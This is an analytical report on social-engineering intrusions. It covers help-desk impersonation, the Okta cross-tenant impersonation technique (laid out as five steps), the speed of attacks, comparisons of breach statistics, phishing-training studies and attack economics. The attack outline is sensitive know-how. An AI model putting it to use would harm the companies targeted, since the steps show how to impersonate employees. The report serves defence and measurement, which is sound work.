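Intruders can also ask employees for help. The Board described attackers who impersonated employees on a company's own Slack, and the FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider gains higher privileges partly by contacting staff through internal tools. If the message comes from a colleague's real account, checking the sender's address won't reveal the deception.

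A ransomware case at a medical technology company shows how far staff trust internal channels. An administrator visited a fake website that offered a malicious copy of an administrative tool. Someone who may well have been trying to help then shared the link on an internal call with a domain administrator, who controls a whole Windows network. According to Palo Alto Networks, the malicious program ran with high privileges as a result, and the attackers went on to disrupt manufacturing and shipping.

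Attackers also exploit software flaws at this stage. One security company told the Board that an estimated 40% to 60% of Lapsus$'s intrusions involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on a Windows network. A company needs to patch its internal systems even if its main worry is attackers who get in by phone.

An intruder with administrator rights can stop a business from working. Large companies run many of their servers as virtual machines, several to one physical computer. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider looks for the software that manages these machines, and for backups. Encrypting the storage underneath the virtual machines disables all of them at once, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's 2025 investigations (Kutscher, 2026).

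Mandiant's ransomware cases, not all of which began with deception, also show attackers using administrators' tools against them. In some, attackers took dozens of powerful logins from a company's password vault in one session, then changed passwords to lock the defenders out. In another, they deleted millions of backup files from cloud storage, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

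Other intruders look for a company's technology. Scattered Spider has copied source code and code-signing certificates, and a similar search at an AI developer could lead towards model weights.

### The second identity provider

An administrator of an identity provider can usually reset other people's logins. Doing this to many employees would attract attention, because each would find that their login no longer worked. In the summer of 2023, attackers found a quieter way to log in as other people. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes it, based on the campaign that hit Caesars and later MGM.

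The method misuses a feature called inbound federation. When one company buys another, each has its own identity provider. The buyer can set its provider to accept logins that the other company's provider has already checked, which avoids creating thousands of new accounts. Okta says this can save months of work in a merger. But the buyer's provider then relies on the other company's provider to establish who each user is.

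The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The attackers persuaded a help desk to reset the MFA on a Super Administrator's account.
2. They used this account to raise the privileges of other accounts or reset other administrators' MFA. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second proof of identity.
3. They connected a second identity provider, which they controlled, to the victim's.
4. In their own provider, they changed a username to match that of a real employee.
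5. The victim's provider accepted the login from the attackers' provider and opened that employee's applications.

To get into the payroll system, for example, the attackers could give their own account the username of somebody in the payroll team and log in as that person. They would not need the employee's password or phone, and the employee would not receive a prompt. Changing the employee's password would not stop them, because they never used it. The company would have to find and remove the extra identity provider.

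The calls were probably the simpler part of the attack. Okta described them as a "consistent pattern" of social engineering and used "novel" only for how the attackers moved around and avoided detection afterwards. The caller needed a believable story, but connecting the second provider required a good understanding of Okta's administrative features.

But the later steps depended on the call. Only a few highly privileged roles can add an identity provider, so the attackers' knowledge of Okta would have been of little use without the reset. Okta told TechTarget that the attackers' behaviour was consistent with Scattered Spider.

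By July 2025, the FBI and CISA no longer listed the technique among the group's current methods, although they thought it might still be in use. Companies may have learned to watch for new identity providers. Many attackers also now want only documents, which they can often steal with an ordinary account.

### How fast intruders move

In the fastest quarter of Unit 42's 2025 cases, attackers went from the first compromise to confirmed data theft in 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes or less in 2024. The median case took two days.

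Palo Alto Networks describes this as a fourfold increase in speed, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Attackers already stole data in under an hour in 19% of cases in 2024, and that share rose only to 22% in 2025. The share within 72 minutes was 25% in 2025 and must have been between 19% and 25% in 2024, so it rose by six percentage points at most.

In some intrusions, one criminal group gets in and passes the access to another, which carries out the theft or extortion. Kutscher reports that the median time Mandiant measured between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant saw hand-offs in only 9% of its 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security.

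The first group often gets in through malicious adverts or ClickFix, a trick that uses a web page to get visitors to run a harmful command. SecurityWeek explains that the first group's software can then install the second group's automatically, so the hand-off may happen with nobody at a keyboard. In one case, the second group's first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection. A company therefore usually has longer than 22 seconds to prevent serious harm, but it can't safely leave a minor malware alert until the next day.

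Discovery is much slower. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Long espionage campaigns and North Korean workers hired under false identities pushed this figure up, but companies that discovered an intrusion themselves still took about nine days. Mandiant and Unit 42 investigate different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many companies discover an intrusion only after their data has been stolen.

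### Where a company can break the chain

Accepting logins only from computers the company manages would stop many live relays, because the attacker logs in from their own machine. Both log entries that Larsen and colleagues published from UNC6671's thefts record an unmanaged device. For contractors who have to use their own computers, Mandiant recommends letting them view documents in a browser without downloading them. The company must also prevent users from enrolling personal devices, or an intruder may enrol one. Device checks do not help much when the attacker has remote control of an approved computer.

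Separate administrator accounts protect the most powerful logins. If administrators use an ordinary account for email and chat, an attacker who captures that login does not immediately gain administrator rights. Mandiant also recommends that nobody hold such rights permanently on Microsoft's cloud. Administrators would request them for a particular task, give a reason and wait for approval. This slows urgent repairs, so a company needs someone available to approve requests at night.

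Okta advises companies to prevent help desk staff from changing highly privileged accounts. With that restriction, a caller who deceived an ordinary agent still could not get a Super Administrator's MFA reset.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Few companies seem to achieve it. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, examined more than 680,000 cloud identities belonging to people and software services. It found that 99% had excessive permissions, some of which had gone unused for at least 60 days. The figure doesn't show how much of this excess access would help an attacker.

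Some employees need access to sensitive data. Odido's customer service workers had to look up customers, but they presumably did not need millions of records at once. A limit on bulk downloads would allow such lookups while slowing mass copying. If a company allowed each user 1,000 files an hour, copying a million files through one account would take about six weeks. Staff with a good reason to export more could ask for an exception. An intruder could still take a few hundred valuable files, so the limit works best alongside tighter access to those files.

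Alerts on new MFA devices can reveal an intruder early. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists the sudden addition of a device to a privileged account as a warning sign. On ordinary accounts, most such alerts would come from employees with new phones. Larsen and colleagues suggest looking for a new device added immediately after a failed or abandoned MFA request, which should leave fewer cases to check. Okta recommends an alert whenever someone creates an identity provider. Most companies rarely do this, so a security team could investigate every alert.

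Once an alert proves genuine, the company has to change the account's password, end its active sessions, remove the attacker's MFA device, disconnect any apps the attacker authorised, and look for new accounts or identity providers. Mandiant advises pausing all MFA registration during an attack so that the intruder cannot add another device.

Palo Alto Networks recommends deciding in advance which of these steps software may take on its own. Software will lock some employees out by mistake, and a company may reasonably want a person to decide whether to cut off a critical system. For an ordinary account, an hour of lost work is usually acceptable, because a quarter of thefts take 72 minutes or less.

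## How often intrusions begin with a deceived person

The cases described so far became well known partly because someone tricked, pressured or bribed an employee, so they are poor evidence of how common these methods are. Better evidence comes from companies that investigate intrusions and publish counts of how the attackers got in.

In figures from Mandiant and Verizon, software flaws are the most common starting point for intrusions, at a little under a third, while plain deception accounts for about a fifth. These figures don't support the claim that most intrusions begin with deception. In attacks on cloud services, however, deception is the most common starting point by a wide margin.

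Kutscher gives the figures for Mandiant's investigations in 2025. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, the American phone company, is much broader. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, investigators and insurers. Johnson's *IR trends Q3 2026* (2026) covers a single quarter of Cisco Talos's work. Unit 42 also publishes a breakdown of its own cases.

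| Source | Period | Cases counted | Began with deception | Began with a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, all Mandiant cases | 2025 | Investigations with a known way in | 17% | 32% |
| Kutscher, cloud cases | 2025 | Intrusions into a victim's cloud services | 38% | 6% |
| Kutscher, ransomware cases | 2025 | Intrusions linked to ransomware | 3% at most | 27% |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | About 20,000 breaches, without staff errors and insider misuse | 22% | 31% |
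| Unit 42 | 2025 | Its own investigations | 33% | 22% |
| Johnson | July to September 2026 | Cisco Talos's investigations | Just over a third | A third |

The deception column combines voice and email phishing for Mandiant, and phishing and pretexting for Verizon. It leaves out stolen passwords, which are the main reason these figures are hard to interpret.

### A range for Mandiant's cases

Of the Mandiant investigations in which the way in was known, 11% began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing, so at least 17% began with a deceived person. Another 9% began with stolen credentials, and 10% with what Mandiant calls prior compromise, in which one group breaks in and a second group uses its access. If all of those cases also began with deception, the total would be 36%, slightly more than the 32% that began with exploits.

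That assumption overcounts deception, because Mandiant's "stolen credentials" include passwords that attackers found in exposed databases and public code repositories, which requires no deception.

But 36% isn't a true ceiling either, because it leaves out four categories that make up the remaining 32% of cases:

- **Web compromise (8%):** This covers malicious adverts, manipulated search results and hijacked websites. Some of these trick a visitor into installing something, while others attack the browser without the visitor's help.
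- **Insiders (6%):** Most were North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false identities. The deceived person in these cases is a recruiter or manager, and the deceit gives the attacker access, so they fit the definition of social engineering. Other insiders sold their logins.
- **Third parties (5%):** The attackers came in through another organisation, where they may or may not have deceived somebody.
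- **Other (13%):** This is a mixture that includes guessed passwords, tampered software updates and the ClickFix trick.

Adding only the North Korean workers raises the minimum to just over 20%. Counting everything except exploits gives 68%, which is clearly too high because some of those intrusions, such as those that begin with a guessed password, deceive nobody. If half of the stolen credentials, prior compromises and web compromises began with a trick, the total would be about 34%, roughly level with exploits. The one-half share is a guess, but a total near a third is easier to defend than either extreme.

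Mandiant's figures suggest that the recent rise of voice phishing reflects attackers moving from email to the phone more than deception becoming more common. Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% in 2025, the same share as email alone in 2023. The comparison is rough because Mandiant refined its categories in 2025 to separate live conversations from emails.

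Small differences between the categories mean little. Mandiant doesn't give its number of cases, but its percentages for victims' industries fit a total of 412. If that total is right, the gap between voice phishing at 11% and stolen credentials at 9% is about eight cases at most. The ransomware breakdown would fit a sample of about 30 cases, in which one more case would move a category by about three percentage points.

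### What Verizon counts

Verizon distinguishes phishing from pretexting by whether the attacker is in a live conversation with the victim. A deceptive email that waits in an inbox is phishing. A phone call or a back-and-forth exchange by email or text is pretexting, even if the call sends the employee to a fake login page. Of the breaches, 16% began with phishing and 6% with pretexting.

Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes, which lowered the figure for credential abuse, the use of stolen or weak logins. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but it would have fallen only to 16% without the new category, so a third of the fall comes from relabelling. Exploits rose from 20% to 31% and would have ranked first either way.

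It is less clear whether pretexting itself has increased. Verizon says in one place that pretexting's share was about the same as the year before, within statistical error, and in another that it rose substantially. Verizon also says that many prominent ransomware breaches began with pretexting, which may have made the method seem more common than it was.

Push Security, which sells protection against attacks on logins, argues that exploits have caught up with identity attacks but not replaced them, because phishing, credential abuse and pretexting add up to 35%, against 31% for exploits. The sum is correct, and useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on better logins. But credential abuse does not always involve deceiving someone. Phishing and pretexting, which plainly do, account for 22%.

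The most misleading statistic is Verizon's finding that 62% of breaches involved a "human element", a category much wider than breaches that began with a deceived person. An employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address counts, although no attacker is involved. The previous edition put the figure at 60%, and DomainTools reproduces its main components: credential abuse in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malware in 7%. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several.

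In the 2026 edition, social engineering featured at any stage in 21% of breaches, about a third of the human-element figure.

### Whether a stolen password counts as deception

The Uber intrusion shows how hard it is to classify a case. The attacker probably bought a contractor's password, and an investigator who recorded only that first step would enter "stolen credentials". But the intrusion also depended on the contractor accepting a login prompt. Verizon counts the first action it can determine, so its deception figures could easily exclude a case like this.

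Investigators also often don't know how an attacker got a password. According to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), Verizon's analysts believed that a huge share of stolen credentials came from phishing but often could not prove it. The 2026 edition says much the same about attacks on web applications, where the logins may have come from phishing, infostealers or earlier breaches.

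Mandiant's definition has a similar problem. Its stolen credentials category typically includes cases in which the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid account. If an employee gave away their login in a call to their personal phone, the case would probably fall into this category unless the employee mentioned the call. Such errors mostly make deception look less common than it is, because an investigator is unlikely to record a call that never happened.

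Verizon tried to trace some of the stolen logins by comparing ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials. Of the victims, 73% had a leak or an infostealer infection within the year. Half of these had one in the 95 days before the gang named them as victims.

This is weak evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, because leaks are very common. The small organisations in the data had a median of seven a year, or one every 52 days, and the larger ones had around 20. A typical organisation would therefore have had a leak in almost any 95-day period, whether or not a ransomware gang attacked it. To show that leaks matter, Verizon would need to compare the victims with similar organisations that were not attacked.

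Even a confirmed infostealer infection doesn't show whether anyone was deceived. Some people install one because it looks like a useful program, which is clearly deception. Others may get one from a family member's download on a shared computer, in which case the person deceived has no connection to the company. The distinction may not matter much to a security team choosing defences, because a second proof of identity helps against a stolen password however the attacker got it. Training, though, helps only if the person deceived works for the company.

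### Why the sources disagree

The investigators see different mixes of cases. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data but 13% of Mandiant's investigations. In Mandiant's figures, plain deception accounts for at most 3% of ransomware cases and 38% of cloud cases. If Mandiant's clients had brought it twice as many cloud cases, deception would have made up a larger share of its total, even if attackers had behaved the same way.

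The companies also have different clients. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, most often at technology and financial companies. An organisation usually calls in such a firm because it has found a serious problem that its own staff can't handle, so the firm never sees intrusions that staff cleaned up themselves. Cisco makes a lot of the network equipment that attackers exploit, so its customers may be more likely to ask Talos for help when that equipment is involved.

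Large campaigns can also shift the figures, because one working exploit can lead to many breaches. In 2025 a group using the name CL0P exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other business records, and then sent extortion emails to the victims. Verizon says it has expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs, which adds cases but also gives a few busy groups more weight. Part of the rise in exploits from 20% to 31% may come from this change.

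Slow patching probably explains some of the rest. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws that Verizon tracked in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, and took 43 days to fix one completely, up from 32. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted work on software flaws, so that surge cannot explain the increase.

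The share of intrusions that begin with deception also depends on a few active groups. SecurityWeek attributes the high share of voice phishing in Mandiant's cloud cases largely to ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Arrests or a change of tactics in those groups could quickly lower that share.

Talos's figures show how much results can vary between short periods. Phishing, which in its count includes phone calls, appeared in more than half of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and in slightly over a third in the third quarter. Attackers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in three months, and one company's cases from a single quarter are a small sample. Exploits of public-facing systems appeared in a third of the third-quarter cases, so close to phishing that a few more cases could have reversed the order.

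Cases with an unknown way in add further uncertainty, which more careful classification of the known cases cannot remove. Mandiant leaves them out of its percentages, which is reasonable only if they resemble the others. If investigators could not identify the route in a third of all cases, for example, the 17% that clearly began with phishing would be 11% of the full total. The true share could then be anywhere from 11%, if none of the unknown cases began with phishing, to 45%, if all of them did.

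None of these figures measures harm. A stolen customer list at a small company and the shutdown at Marks & Spencer each count as one breach, so a fairly uncommon route can still cause a large part of the damage. The figures also don't show how often attempts succeed, because investigators rarely hear about the calls and exploits that failed.

### Intrusions that nobody notices

Companies can only hire investigators for intrusions they know about. Extortionists reveal an intrusion when they demand money. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, compared with 14% across all its investigations. Spies have good reason to stay silent, so figures based on investigations almost certainly underrepresent them.

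By the time investigators find spies, the evidence of how they entered may be gone. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases lasted 122 days before discovery. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so in more than half of these cases such a company would have already deleted the records of the first day. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions involving Brickstorm, a malicious program that keeps a hidden way into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

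Better records might raise or lower the share of intrusions attributed to deception. Many spies get in through devices at the edge of a network, such as VPN servers and routers, which often can't run ordinary security software. Talos investigated several long intrusions at telecoms companies and attributed most of them to Chinese state-sponsored groups, including one known as Salt Typhoon. Johnson reports that the attackers routinely used valid logins and a known flaw in the web page for managing network equipment. They didn't need to speak to anyone, and they switched off logging once inside.

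Social engineering was part of about a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data. Some attackers spent a long time building a relationship with a target. They posed as recruiters to get inside information, or asked an employee to help fix software that contained hidden malware. An approach like this may take place entirely on the employee's own computer and personal accounts, so the employer would not have the messages. The employee may also be reluctant to admit having considered another job.

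An undetected spy could therefore have entered by either route. Incident counts are reasonably good evidence about ransom-seeking criminals but much weaker evidence about government espionage.

### Where deception comes first

Deception's lead is clearest in cloud intrusions. Voice phishing began 23% of Mandiant's cloud cases and email phishing 15%, compared with 6% for exploits. This makes sense because the cloud provider maintains the software and usually fixes it for all customers at once. For an attacker who wants one customer's files, getting a login is generally easier than finding a flaw in Microsoft's or Salesforce's systems.

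Even in the cloud, plain deception accounts for less than half of cases. The share passes half only if we add the 16% that began with stolen credentials, some of which attackers will have obtained without deceiving anyone. Another 17% came through third parties. In one campaign, attackers broke into a software supplier, stole authentication tokens belonging to many of its customers, and used them to enter the customers' systems. The customers' employees could not have prevented this by being more careful.

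The share of breaches that begin with phishing also varies by type of victim. In finance and insurance, Verizon found that phishing began 20% of breaches and exploits 22%, before counting phone calls. In retail, phishing began 9% and exploits 42%, in the same period as the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Those two attacks were among the most damaging of the year, but they were not typical of how attackers get into retailers' systems. Phishing also began only 9% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 16% overall. That fits the idea that impersonation works better at large companies, where employees expect to hear from colleagues they have never met, although small businesses may also be worse at working out how a breach began.

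The use of voice phishing varies widely by region. It was the second most common route in Mandiant's cases in the Americas, at 14%, but was not among the top three in the Asia-Pacific region or in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where exploits accounted for 51% of cases. Language may be one reason. The Com's members sound most convincing to employees who work in English, and the callers who targeted Odido needed a Dutch speaker.

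Ransomware is the most surprising exception, since discussions of social engineering so often cite MGM and Marks & Spencer. The most common way in across Mandiant's ransomware cases was prior compromise, where another group had already broken in, at 30%. Exploits followed at 27% and guessed passwords at 20%. Deception may still have played a part in the earlier break-ins, because they most often began with web compromises, some of which rely on fake downloads. But web compromises usually catch whoever visits the page, rather than a help desk agent the attacker has studied.

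At a company with good technical defences, deception probably accounts for a larger share of intrusions than average. Suppose a company similar to Mandiant's clients patched quickly enough to prevent four-fifths of the exploits, and changed nothing else. For every 17 intrusions that began with voice or email phishing, about six would begin with a software flaw, instead of 32. Phishing would then outnumber exploits by almost three to one, although the number of deceived employees would not have changed. This may be why the claim that people are the main way in sounds right to security staff at well-run companies.

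Fast patching cannot prevent every intrusion, however. The three flaws that Mandiant most often saw attackers exploit in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Mandiant describes all three as zero-days, so the earliest victims had no fix to install.

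## Why cheap deception keeps working

A criminal who wants a ransom has little reason to prefer one way in over another, apart from what it costs. The cost includes preparation, failed attempts and the risk of prison. If the attacker keeps trying until something works, one success costs roughly:

preparation + (price of one attempt ÷ chance that it works) + (chance of arrest × cost of the punishment)

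A trick that nearly always fails can still be a good choice if each attempt is cheap. If a phone call costs $20 and works one time in 50, a success costs about $1,000 in calls. For an attacker who wants one company's files, that is a better buy than a $1 million exploit that always works.

### What attackers pay

Most known prices come from advertisements or estimates, because criminals don't publish their financial accounts. The security company Dataminr reported in early 2026 that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters was offering recruits $500 to $1,000 for each call to a help desk. At the expensive end of the market, Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits for resale to governments, published a price list in 2024.

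| What the buyer gets | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A SIM swap by a phone shop employee | From $500 to $1,000 | Reported to the Cyber Safety Review Board |
| A call to a help desk | $500 to $1,000 | Recruitment offer |
| Access from a Comcast employee | $3,000 | Advertised offer |
| The means to start a Lapsus$-style attack | A few thousand dollars | The Board's estimate |
| SIM swaps by a phone company insider | Up to $20,000 a week | Advertised offer |
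| A zero-day exploit for iPhones | $5 million to $7 million | Broker's offer |

A Lapsus$-style attack costs about a thousandth as much as the iPhone exploit, but this comparison exaggerates the advantage of deception. Few ransom gangs need to break into an iPhone, and exploits for ordinary business software usually cost less. Exploits for known flaws are often free, because researchers publish working examples once a fix exists. Against a company that hasn't installed the fix, such an exploit may be cheaper than a phone call. That helps explain why more intrusions still begin with software flaws than with deception. Deception has its largest cost advantage against companies that patch quickly, where the alternative is a zero-day.

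A zero-day also loses much of its value once a fix is out, but a cover story about an MFA update that fails at one company can work at another the same day. These exploit prices date from 2024, however, and AI has since begun to make software flaws cheaper to find.

### Two hundred phone calls

The formula used earlier for login prompts also applies to phone calls. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt works, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

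Companies that test their own staff with fake calls and texts provide a reasonable starting value for *p* in phone attacks. Verizon found that the median success rate in these tests was 40% higher than in email tests. Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the rates as about 2% for phone tests and 1.4% for email tests. Ucar runs Keepnet, which sells such tests and supplied some of the data. The phone figure is based on only 35 campaigns and combines texts with calls.

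The table shows what a 2% success rate implies, and what happens if training cuts it by a fifth, to 1.6%.

| People approached | Chance of at least one success at 2% | At 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 55% |
| 100 | 87% | 80% |
| 200 | 98% | 96% |

At a company with thousands of employees, an attacker whose first calls fail can keep calling other people. To reduce the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts to 10%, the company would have to ensure that only about one attempt in 1,900 (0.05%) succeeds. None of the training programmes described below achieves a rate close to that.

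The cut still raises the average number of calls needed for a success from 50 to about 63, so each success costs the attacker 25% more. That may be enough to send a criminal elsewhere if the profit was already thin.

Not every click in a test would lead to a breach in a real attack, either, because the employee might stop before entering a password or the company might block the login. If only one click in five gives the attacker a usable session, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls to 55%, and the same training lowers it to 47%. Training therefore helps more at a company whose other defences already stop most attacks.

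The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is only partly true. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who didn't. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, so an attacker who keeps trying the same few careful employees will do worse than the formula predicts.

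If an attacker approaches 200 different people with an average success rate of 2%, differences in how easily people are fooled slightly raise the chance that at least one of them falls for it, because the easiest targets more than make up for the hardest.

Circumstances that affect every call matter more. Suppose half of all cover stories work on nobody and the other half work on 4% of people. The average is still 2%, but an attacker who uses one story for all 200 calls has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, because that story may work on nobody. A warning from the security team has a similar effect because it makes everyone harder to fool. Attackers can respond by changing the story, which takes little effort.

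The 2% itself is uncertain. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, a 2026 study, reverses Verizon's order, with success rates of 6.6% for voice phishing and 48.3% for email phishing. Distrust was the most common reason participants gave for refusing the phone approaches. People answering a researcher's questions may be warier than people in the middle of a working day, so these figures probably reflect which scenarios seemed believable more than how people respond to real calls.

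### What training changes

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The best test of this took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) followed 19,789 employees who received fake emails over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error message.

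Training helped slightly. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, a relative reduction of about a tenth, which is half the one-fifth cut in the table above. The choice of email, which an attacker controls, mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

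The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The design also misses most staff, because only those who click see the page. About 10% clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, so many of the people who needed training had looked safe earlier.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but didn't finish it. People who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with, although the researchers found no similar benefit among those who finished a static page. They also found no link between failure rates and how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual security course.

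In an earlier experiment, training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a large company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. In a later survey, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suggest that some employees came to believe the company was protecting them.

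The same experiment found that a warning banner above suspicious emails cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, and that a short warning worked about as well as a detailed one. Employees see no such banner when an attacker calls their personal mobile.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied compulsory training by randomly assigning staff at an American financial technology company to video lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training before a phishing test. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study then received one fake email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email. Harder emails raised the click rate from 7% to 15%. The untrained group was small because regulations required most employees to take the training on time, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

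*Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster about the research, attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training. The full paper found no significant effect, and this finding deserves more weight because it comes with the complete design and analysis.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim in favour of training. The study covered more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a monthly test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to about 4.2% in the last quarter of the year.

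That is a large fall, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. The emails varied from month to month, and their failure rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have caused part of the improvement. Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again, but with about ten emails each and an average failure rate of 5.1%, chance alone would produce a figure of about 78%.

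In the study, recent recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of the failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. A company that trains everyone in January and hires through the year will keep adding people who don't yet know what a normal request looks like.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns email. In one small phone experiment, four callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and asked them to download a program from an untrusted website. Of the employees who had not been warned about such scams, 46% (12 of 26) did so, compared with 9% (one of 11) of those warned one week earlier and 55% (six of 11) of those warned two weeks earlier. The groups were too small to show exactly how long a warning remains effective, but the results suggest that it can work well for a short time, which would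 make it most useful when a company knows that callers are active.

A later experiment by Lain's group, which Ho and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. Most of the benefit of training may come from the reminder, which costs much less than a course.

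### One early report

The best argument for involving staff is that they can report attacks. A company can't expect all 200 employees to resist a caller, but it may need only one of them to raise the alarm in time.

In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, a company's employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it on about 9% of the fake ones. Around 10% of those reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees at a similar company, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes.

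Suppose an attacker phones employees one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of falling for the call and a 9% chance of reporting it immediately. Suppose the first report lets the company stop the campaign. Most calls lead to neither outcome and can be ignored. Of the rest, 2 in 11 succeed, so the attacker has an 18% chance of getting in before the first report. Without reporting, the chance over 200 calls would be 98%.

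Real reporting will do less than this. Reports take time to arrive, and an attacker can hire several people to call at once. Employees can't use the report button in their email program for a call to their own phone. The company also has to act on the reports it gets. Some Twitter employees reported the calls in 2020, and the attackers got in anyway. But even a partly effective system reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets, which matters more than cutting the success rate by a fifth.

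In a study at a different company, Rozema and Davis grouped the results by email and by type of training. In 36% to 55% of these groups, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. Training didn't significantly improve these figures either.

Reporting also seems sustainable. Lain and colleagues saw no decline in reporting over 15 months, and employees reported more when they received feedback that they had caught a real threat. About 68% of the reports were accurate. The company had given 21,000 people the reporting button, but software sorted most of the reports and left the IT department only about one and a half reports a day to examine by hand. In the last five months of the study, the reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns.

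### When security advice costs too much

Employees who close a training page within 10 seconds may be making a sensible decision. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about ordinary internet users in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Security advice takes time from everyone who follows it, but only a few of them would have been harmed without it.

Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes more than one second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack, even if the advice works perfectly.

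The argument is weaker inside a company, because the employee who gives away a login bears little of the loss. Marks & Spencer had about 50,000 people on its systems and expected the attack on it to cost £300 million. If each of them spent an extra minute a day on security, at an assumed £20 an hour and 230 working days a year, it would cost nearly £4 million a year, which would be well worth paying if it reliably prevented such an attack.

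If the extra minute only cut the success rate from 2% to 1.6%, it would lower the chance of a breach by about two percentage points against an attacker who makes 200 calls. That reduction is worth roughly £6.6 million if every breach costs £300 million, so the measure would pay for itself only if the company faced such a campaign more often than about once every two years. These figures are invented, but they show how Herley's reasoning applies to employers, who should count staff time as a cost and weigh it against the reduction in risk. A measure that needs no daily effort from 50,000 people is much easier to justify.

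### Why most people escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio examined why most of the many people who use weak passwords and ignore security advice come to no harm in a given year. If attackers always found the weakest point, far more people would be victims.

On one account, an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone the attacker tries. An attacker usually can't tell in advance which strangers have both poor security and money worth stealing. If trying them all would cost more than it brings in, the attack doesn't happen, and people with weak defences are protected by the other targets who would have yielded nothing.

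In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that anyone who spends effort on individual victims must find people worth much more than average. This is possible only if wealth is concentrated in a few targets and the attacker can identify them. Phone calls should fit this theory well, since each one takes a person's time.

Large companies meet both conditions. Their size is public, and so are many of their employees' names and jobs. The attacker wants what an employee's login can open, so the employee's own savings don't matter. This is why a junior customer service worker at Odido was an excellent target, despite being a poor one as a private individual.

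A rough calculation shows how much an attacker's profit depends on the choice of victim. At $500 to $1,000 a call and a 2% success rate, an attacker spends $25,000 to $50,000 on calls for each success. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay and that the median payment was $139,875. If the same figures applied here, an average success would bring in about $43,000, which might not cover the calls. The payments to BlackFile that Google studied averaged $750,000. With the same share of victims paying, each success would bring in more than $230,000.

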